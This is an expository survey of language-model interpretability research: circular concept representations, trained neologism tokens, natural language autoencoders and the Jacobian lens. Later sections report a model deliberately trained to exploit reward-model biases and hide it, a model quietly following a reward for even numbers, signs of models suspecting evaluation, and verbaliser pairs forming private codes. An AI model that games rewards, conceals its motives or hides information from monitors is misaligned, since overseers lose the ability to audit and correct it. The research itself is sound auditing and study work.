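All these dictionaries assume that a concept is a direction and that an activation can have more or less of it. The days of the week do not fit this assumption. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found weekdays and months arranged in circles, which models use for arithmetic that wraps around.

Suppose Monday is at 0° on a circle and each later day is another 360/7 ≈ 51.4° round. The position of day k, counting Monday as 0, is

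(cos(51.4° × k), sin(51.4° × k))

Thursday is at about 154°. Moving four days later adds another 206°, for a total of 360°, which is Monday. The model can therefore add days by rotating.

No single direction can represent the cyclic order of the days. The direction (1, 0) gives both Tuesday and Sunday a reading of 0.62. Readings along any other direction also rise over one part of the week and fall over the rest, so days from opposite sides of the circle end up next to each other. Pushing an activation further along Tuesday's direction moves it off the circle instead of to Wednesday.

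A dictionary could have a feature for each day of the week and reconstruct all seven accurately. Each feature would have a correct label, such as "Tuesday", but the list would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday or that Sunday leads back to Monday. The missing term is "circle", an existing English word for something that a dictionary of separate directions cannot express.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours. Colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses these shapes and that they are not just a product of how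 the researchers plotted the data.

Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries spread each shape over many overlapping features, most of which respond to only part of it. Among the features for calendar years, for example, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. In principle, a few features that always activate together could instead span the space that contains the shape. The spreading could explain why different runs disagree, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces, and why steering with a single feature often works badly.

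Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features into shapes by looking at which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. Comparing the features' directions did not show which ones belonged together. Their method recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and found one they had not been looking for, which tracked the amount of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Once they had found this shape, they could describe it in ordinary English. This example supports Pierucci and colleagues, who treat the form of a representation and whether people can understand it as separate questions.

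Pierucci and colleagues list research that uses candidates other than circles and bowls, representing categories as many-sided solids and multi-token words as ordered sets of directions.

### Too few terms, the wrong kind of term, or noise

The remainder could consist of features the dictionary lacks, structures that are not single directions, or noise that needs no term. The size of the error is a poor guide to which. Suppose a dictionary has N evenly spaced directions around the circle of hues and uses only the nearest one. The largest share of an activation's squared length that it can miss is

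sin²(180° / N)

The error is 19% with 7 directions, 5% with 14 and about 1% with 28. It shrinks as it would if the dictionary had only lacked enough terms, but none of the added terms describes the circle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise notes that curvature can require more features without setting a lower limit on the error.

If a dictionary lacks terms, new features should also reduce its error on particular subjects, recur in other runs and affect the model's behaviour when researchers change them. The feature for "make sure" passes part of this test, since the smaller dictionary's error was especially high where that feature was active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on a single subject area explained about 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope ones, which suggests that general dictionaries lack many specialised terms.

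If the terms are the wrong kind, individual features should vary between runs while the region they cover stays the same. A few coordinates on a shape should then reconstruct new activations as accurately as many more separate features do. Moving along the shape should also change the model's answers in order, while moving in a straight line should not. Bhalla and colleagues showed these ordered changes for several concepts, but most of the remaining error has no known shape.

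If the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is only noise, it should make no difference to the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by replacing the reconstruction error on one passage with an error of similar size from an unrelated passage. If the model's answers stay the same across many kinds of task, that part of the activation probably needs no term. The test would have to compare individual answers as well as average performance, because the error could contain something that matters on only one input, such as a memorised fact.

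In a related test, Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the dictionary's output. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, but this does not show that the nonlinear part contains missing concepts. In the dog contract example, adding back (1.92, −1.44) would also restore the original activation, even though the dictionary already had features for both dogs and contracts. Fixing an error like that requires a better dictionary but no new term.

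## New words trained into a language model

Researchers write the labels in a feature dictionary for one another and never give them to the model. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a shared vocabulary of new words, or neologisms, that a person can type into a prompt and a model can respond to.

The argument starts from three problems. First, people and machines have different concepts, as AlphaZero's chess ideas suggest. Second, researchers have to decide how much detail to communicate. A record of every calculation is too detailed to use, while the statement that AlphaZero will sacrifice pieces for a better position is too vague to predict its moves. Third, researchers tend to see what they hope to see, so they readily recognise human ideas such as safety or sentiment in a network's activations.

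A new word would let people refer to a machine's concept before they understand it, without implying that it matches a human one. Hewitt and colleagues also expect words to settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely apply, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" falls in between. But ordinary words reach that level because speakers keep using some and drop others. A trained word's level of detail depends on the examples a researcher picks, so it may be too narrow or too broad.

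One objection is that English already has enough words. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand a concept that nobody can describe. On this view, a new word only names something researchers still cannot explain, and they need better ways to translate what a model does into English.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description may always exist, so their case depends on how useful trained words are. The words would have to work better than English phrases, combine as freely as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", or help researchers find descriptions they would otherwise miss.

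Some evidence suggests that a word can be more useful to a model than its definition. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) tested several open models on short problems involving XOR, an operation that compares two bits and returns 1 if they differ. Each prompt contained three worked examples. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a written description of the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned how to use it from many contexts. Models have not seen a newly coined word in use, so they have to be trained to use it.

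### Training a single embedding

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea in depth on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added a token to its vocabulary and initialized the token's embedding with a copy of an unrelated English word's embedding. They then trained only that new embedding.

Training for each behaviour used 700 questions, each with an added request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where ~short is the new token. The spelling is for human readers; the model receives only the token's embedding. Each training example paired an answer that showed the behaviour, written by a stronger model following an English instruction, with a typical Gemma answer. Training makes the first answer more probable after the new word and the second less probable.

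Let g₊ be the change in the log-probability of the wanted answer since training began, and g₋ the change for the ordinary answer. In simplified notation, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (g₊ − g₋)) − log σ(β × g₊)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. The first part is small when the wanted answer has gained on the ordinary one. Suppose β is 0.2, the wanted answer has gained 10 and the ordinary one has lost 5. The loss is then 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18. If the wanted answer has instead lost 10 and the ordinary one 25, the difference between them is still 15, so the first part is still 0.05, but the second part is 2.13. Without the second part, training could succeed by making both answers improbable. This happened in early experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, and the model's text degenerated.

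The model learns the new word only from examples, without a definition. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, its behaviour on prompts without the word does not change.

### Asking the model what the word means

Researchers had already tried to interpret soft prompts, which are trained embeddings placed in front of a model's input. One method is to look up the vocabulary word closest to each embedding. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesised that this can fail completely, because for any task and any chosen text, there is a soft prompt that performs the task nearly as well as the best one but whose closest words are that text, even if the text is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) instead drew descriptions from the model's internal representations of the soft prompt. For a soft prompt trained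 to separate opinions from facts, one description included the phrase "subjective opinion or objective fact".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma what each new word meant, a method they call self-verbalisation. They asked for synonyms and used a questionnaire of 12 prompts about what answers that fit the word are like. They wrote the first few words of each reply themselves so that Gemma would address the question. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the replies into one long instruction.

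A model can invent an answer to questions like these, so the researchers tested the answers with plug-in evaluation. They removed the new word from the prompt, put the synonym or description in its place and measured the behaviour again. They reported each result as

share of gap closed = (score − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. If a prompt brings the average down to 7.0, it closes 35.9 / 41.7 = 86% of the gap. The share exceeds 100% when the effect is stronger than in the training examples.

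| Behaviour | Normal answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 17% |
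| Refusing | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words changed Gemma's behaviour about as much as the training examples called for, except when the goal was longer answers. The long descriptions did nearly as well on average, and most of their shortfall comes from one behaviour, "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the words 90%.

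The researchers also trained words for five concepts from AxBench, a set of tests that Wu and colleagues built from feature labels. With the word for islands, a model's answer to a question about getting promoted might describe the user as surrounded by water with no way to reach "the promotion mainland". The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 that also counts fluency and relevance, while prompts that stated the concept in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92. For these concepts, the new words worked about as well as English but not better.

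### What plug-in evaluation can miss

A description can score well and still be inaccurate. The description of the word trained on wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but it was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. The training examples were instead answers with factual or other serious errors. A judge who scores answers only for wrongness will give both kinds of answer a high score.

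Averages can also hide disagreement over individual answers. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word from 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They replaced every occurrence of "hallucinations" with the new word. They then told a Llama model not to generate the new word's concept while it answered 1,000 trivia questions. For comparison, they put the full definitions in the prompt and told the model not to generate hallucinations.

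The model hallucinated in 21.9% of its answers with the trained word, 21.6% with the full definitions, and 28.7% with neither. But the word and the definitions often gave different results on the same question. Their agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By a standard that compares only averages, the definitions would look like an excellent account of what the new word does. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) discusses standards of this kind, under which a wording counts as faithful if it performs about as well as the soft prompt it came from.

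Both methods reduced hallucinations mainly by making the model decline more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly, so correct answers fell from 25.1% to about 17.5%. The model had a usable concept of hallucination but could not identify which of its own answers were hallucinations.

### "Lack" as a synonym for brevity

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained on one-sentence answers. The output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonyms included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". None of these obviously means "in one sentence", and the Greek definition was made up.

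The researchers nevertheless asked for "a lack answer". Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Its recipe for tiramisu ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had never received the trained embedding, so the effect must come from how both models respond to the English word "lack". The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that have a similar effect on a model but seem unrelated to people.

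Asking for "a record answer", which uses another of Gemma's suggestions, left the average at 42.8 sentences. This is evidence that adding just any noun to the request does not shorten an answer. The transfer to Gemini is less impressive than transfer to an unrelated model would be, because Google makes both and based Gemma on the research behind Gemini. The main evidence that people do not share the synonym is the researchers' surprise, but some people asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing from it.

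Even so, "lack" is a clear case of control without understanding. People can use it to shorten answers, but they could not have predicted this effect from the word's meaning, and nobody has shown why it works. A word can also have a fitting meaning without the expected effect. Gemma's synonyms for the word trained on long answers were sensible, including "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", but asking for a "detailed" answer produced 733 words on average, slightly fewer than the usual 778.

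Some of Gemma's odd synonyms may reflect where a new word's embedding started as much as what training added. The embeddings of the words for using "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers all started as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and those for the flattery word included "unmatched", "unique" and "individual". The embedding of the word for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the word's synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

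### The word "like"

The word trained to make Gemma say "like" as often as possible raised the share of "like" in Gemma's answers from 0.3% of words to slightly more than the 9.0% in the training examples. The long description raised it only to about 3%, and no synonym closed more than 5% of the gap between 0.3% and 9.0%.

Gemma's replies to the questionnaire help explain this. It wrote that such answers focus on individual elements and present "a single, focused thought or idea", which again sounds like the starting word. In other replies, it said it would be enthusiastic or slightly awkward. It kept using "like" in the replies but did not describe this behaviour.

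Gemini's summary mentioned fillers such as "like" and "you know?", but only as one detail in a paragraph about a solitary, introspective tone. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma repeatedly using "like" instead of finding a description of that habit. If so, even the 32% overstates how well Gemma described the new word. The same concern applies to the other long descriptions, because a summariser can infer that a word causes flattery from replies that are themselves flattering.

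The researchers described this behaviour briefly and accurately in English when they told the model that wrote the training examples to use the word "like" as much as possible. The behaviour was therefore already expressible, although Gemma failed to express it. A model's poor description of its own behaviour is weak evidence that a concept can't be expressed in English.

Every behaviour in the seven experiments began as an English instruction, which limits what they can show about the need for new vocabulary. An earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues came closer to naming a machine concept. They had a Gemma model rate seven of its own answers to each question, then trained the word ~good on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for "extremely ~good" answers, the model later rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, a modest increase over the 3.2 it gave "extremely not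 ~good" ones. In one example, the model responded to the first request with an effusive recipe for tiramisu and to the second by refusing to give one. The word helped the researchers find examples of what the model rates highly, which they then described in ordinary English.

### Recognising without describing

A person who knows a word can usually recognise new examples of what it names as well as produce them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested whether models can do the same with trained words. For use in a safety method, they wanted words for bad behaviour, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. In pilot tests on two small Qwen models, they trained words only on requests of the form "Give me a ~word answer", as in the Gemma experiments. They then asked the models which new answers showed the behaviour. The words failed in 11 of 12 tests.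 A word trained only in commands may therefore be a poor name for a behaviour, even if it changes the model's answers.

Words did much better when they were trained on questions, such as whether an answer contained the behaviour or which of two answers contained more of it. In the main experiments, which used three models with 27 to 32 billion weights, all but one set of words scored 93–100% on recognising and comparing examples. The models were much less reliable when they had to produce the word themselves to name an example.

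Africa and Holmes also asked each model for one-word explanations of the sports word, 90 times in all. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but it also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence" a few times each. Gemma mostly answered "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word the embedding started from. All three models could use the word to sort new answers, but only Qwen could partly explain it. Longer explanations might have been better, as they were in the earlier Gemma experiments, but these results show that a model can recognise what a word applies to without being able to describe it.

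### Combining trained words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expected new words to combine with one another and with ordinary English. How well they combine depends heavily on how researchers train them. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words with a single form of request, prompts that combined two of them closed 52% of the gap on average. Training on 16 phrasings, some of them negated ("not ~short"), raised this to 76%. Also keeping the embeddings from growing too large improved results on single words and negation, but lowered the figure for pairs to 54%.

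Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. Their word ~short closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for English instructions. Their word ~kidmode, for answers suited to schoolchildren, closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for English instructions. The trained words again had no clear advantage over English. When the researchers used both words in one prompt, the figures fell to 84.5% for shortness and 23.4% for suitability for children.

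When asked to describe ~kidmode answers, Mistral also invented the words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and defined the second as making things simple and easy to understand. Unlike the Gemma researchers, Park and colleagues had not blocked the model from writing the new token. They suspect that the invented words were failed attempts to write ~kidmode, which would make them errors rather than names for machine concepts.

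New words combine better with other instructions when their training examples include such combinations. Berthon and colleagues trained new words, each a sequence of 20 new tokens, for operations on strings of digits, such as moving every digit one place to the right. They then tested each word alongside an operation it had never appeared with in training. For one word, accuracy was 36% when it had only appeared alone in training, and 85% when it had appeared in combinations of up to three operations. Two words trained separately also worked together without further training.

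In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a word for "and". They first trained separate words for instructions such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". They then froze these words and trained only the word for "and", on pairs of instructions. It also worked for new pairs, for behaviours it had not been trained to connect, and for groups of three. They report better results with the trained words than with English instructions alone, and the best results with both. This supports the claim that a trained word can add something to an English phrase, though only for controlling a model, and only for instructions that English already expresses.

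Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained three words together, one each for answers that are short, contain more numbers, or are ~likely. An answer is ~likely if Gemini gives it a higher probability than a reference answer. This definition is exact, but a reader can't tell from it what such answers look like. Gemma produced ~likely answers 67% of the time with the trained word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers and answers with more numbers, the examples worked as well as the trained words or better.

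Gemma seems to have learned, in part, that likely answers are often short, since 63% of its ~likely answers also counted as short. When the researchers asked for answers that were both ~likely and full of numbers, only 24% met the ~likely goal. The word may therefore stand for several properties that tend to raise probability, some of which conflict with other requests. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues published self-descriptions for only the seven simple behaviours. A description of ~likely would be a harder test, because the researchers did not start with an English account of what ~likely answers have in common.

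## Describing a model's activations in ordinary English

If people need no new vocabulary to describe what happens inside a model, it should be possible to describe an activation in English well enough to rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a Claude model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

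The pair resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of active features. A sparse autoencoder is limited to a fixed set of features, but text can combine any words, including in ways nobody planned for. Researchers also don't have to choose a concept in advance, unlike when they trained new words into Gemma.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

The verbaliser receives the activation as if it were the embedding of a token, inside a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. The reconstructor reads the explanation, and a final adjustment converts its own activation into an estimate of the original. Training moves this estimate closer to the original and makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts that lead to small errors. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

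FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to mean)

Suppose two activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 8 from it. If the reconstructions are (3, 1) and (1, 3), each has a squared error of 2, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because it had never been given an activation in place of an embedding, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about". This training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training the pair together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

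The summaries also kept the explanations in English, as did a penalty for drifting from their style. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the score rose. Rewarding reconstruction alone therefore does not favour English, and the final scores show how much the explanations can convey when training also keeps them in English.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

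Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, although nothing in the prompts called for it. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka. The verbaliser's texts referred to Russian at positions before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word does not seem to have been the trigger.

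The texts described the user as really a native Russian speaker, apparently because of slight and misleading cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the names of languages in the texts for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the texts repeatedly named the language the model eventually used, well before its answer began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

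This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. To predict such a response, a model would have to work out the original language from the English prompt, so training would reward attention to small hints about a user's native language. The researchers searched the training data for such examples and found them.

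Existing English words could always express this explanation, but the researchers had no reason to pick it from the many other things that might have been wrong. It also covers why the model learned the behaviour, which Jalal-Kamali's account of "derail" did not. The verbaliser supplied the hypothesis, but the evidence came from elsewhere, mainly the faulty data. An even stronger test would be to train a model without those examples and check whether the switching disappears.

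### Private codes and invented details

A high score could be misleading if the passages carried information in a code that only the two copies could read, for example in the order of the passages. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

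However, a verbaliser and its reconstructor can develop a private code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small pairs of them on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser wrote some false statements that its partner relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly made little use of this wording, which suggests that it was a convention between the original pair.

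Dingeto also examined a publicly released pair for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing specific claims in its texts one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though the true share is probably higher because the test often failed to detect information known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the whole text did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it. The score therefore depends much more on the text's general subject than on its details.

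The false claims in the Claude texts follow the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. It was more reliable about themes than details. For example, it described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a source the passage did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the research, gives an example in which the description of a poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although nothing like it appeared in the poem.

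Claims that recur in the texts for several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes, as they did with "Russian". Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether a particular claim is true.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

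### Identifying a state without explaining it

People can check claims about the input by reading it, but claims about what the model is doing with it are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction doesn't test such claims at all. They imagine a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

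A text from which an activation can be reconstructed identifies that activation, but may still misdescribe what it does. Researchers have to intervene on the model to check the description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing the texts. They returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference:

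change = (reconstruction from edited text) − (reconstruction from original text)

About half of the attempts succeeded, with the model ending the second line in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not work on Opus 4.6, but worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

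Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and steered along the difference, odd answers became more common. Steering along a random direction had less effect.

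Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and that the same edit would affect either one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations, but it does show that the edited words correspond to something that affects the model's choice, which the reconstruction score could not have shown.

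More worryingly, Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want the method to work. Researchers could find the faulty translations in the training data, but they have no record of whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion in the texts for 26% of problems in a popular coding test and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also changes as expected when researchers make a test more realistic or steer the model towards or away from suspicion. So the texts reflect some feature of tests, though that feature could simply be an artificial style of prompt.

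### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Researchers can work around the lack of a record by giving a model a secret themselves. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

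Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the common cause of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic, agents that could use the verbaliser but not search the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without the verbaliser succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

One of those tools, a feature dictionary, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model's biases. The researchers had trained both the dictionary and the verbaliser on general text that did not include the invented study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned about the study, and could express the missing idea by combining ordinary English words. In successful audits, it described the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases" or something similar.

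Even so, the agents with the verbaliser failed more than four times out of five. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, and the verbaliser gave them no advantage beyond that. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from verbalisers trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

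In a milder example, Bazzani and Mossing tested how well the small model Qwen3-8B could identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given a verbaliser's descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the passage itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. All the answers were ordinary words, such as an age group or the name of a language.

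Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations to form analogies, which produced activations that came from no real text. The resulting descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, so a verbaliser can also describe at least some of these combinations.

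### The variance that the text does not recover

Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that 20% to 40% of the variance is still missing, but they don't measure how much of the activation English cannot express.

Some of the missing variance is probably information that the verbaliser could express but has not yet learned to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that some abilities kept improving for most of training, including the ability to reveal a secret word that researchers had trained a model to withhold.

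Length is another limit. The explanations are no more than about 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of that length can carry at most

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 8,300 bits

An activation with 4,000 entries, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but a text as short as this paragraph could not specify every possible activation exactly. A longer text could list the entries, but the list would be as useless to a reader as a printout of the weights.

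Some of the missing variance may be unimportant, because the score counts every difference between an activation and its reconstruction, whether or not it affects the model's behaviour. Conversely, details that help a human auditor may contribute little to the score, so the verbaliser learns to use its limited space for something else. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the texts became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers later in training, even while reconstruction kept improving.

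The text doesn't express all of the recovered variance either. A reconstructor given "Korean history" can fill in patterns typical of activations for such passages, including ones that the text doesn't mention and nobody has described, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the activation has been put into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave open the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", or held in a form the model cannot put into language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour, which a model might be unable to state even if other methods could detect it. But a person who found the trigger by another route could presumably describe it, so the verbaliser's failure would not make the trigger inexpressible. Stronger evidence would be a remainder that persists despite much longer training and longer texts, that changes the model's behaviour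 when researchers restore it, and that people who study it still cannot describe, but nobody has yet found one.

### Words a model is poised to say

Two months later, in July 2026, Anthropic published a method that takes less compute and does not need a second model to write descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction tends to make the model say that token, either immediately or later.

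To find these directions, the researchers work out how a tiny change to an activation would alter the model's final layer, at the same position and at every later one. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is either the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's stored list of numbers for each token is then used to turn the result into a ranking of words. The averaging matters because changing an activation in some direction might lead to the word "spider" in one text by accident, but if it does so across many texts, the direction is more likely to be connected with spiders in general.

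One prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activity along the "spider" direction with the same amount along the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step like this, similar replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

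Only about 25 of these directions are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from so few directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The median share was 6–7% even in activations recorded just as the model was about to talk about a particular concept.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped only the J-space part of the concept for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest, which held about 93% of the variance, this happened in only 5% of trials, even though both changes were scaled to the same size. The share of variance is a poor guide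 to importance here, as it is for the errors of feature dictionaries and for the 20–40% of variance that the verbaliser's texts do not recover.

### What the model can do without them

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, to avoid blocking its answers. Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent. Even with directions removed across the widest range of layers, it answered multiple-choice questions, judged the sentiment of a text and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

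The model did much worse on other tasks. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced the words it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

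A model can use the same fact through the J-space for one task and without it for another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

To continue a text with lines of even length, a model must keep track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and the model answered 46. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same exchange had no effect on where the model broke lines while continuing the text.

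The line count is easy to describe in English, and the model can report it when prompted. So although the J-space covers less than 10% of the variance, the rest isn't necessarily inexpressible. The J-space contains what the model is ready to output at a given moment, which may be much less than what it could output, or what people could say about the model.

### Objections to the workspace and limits of the lens

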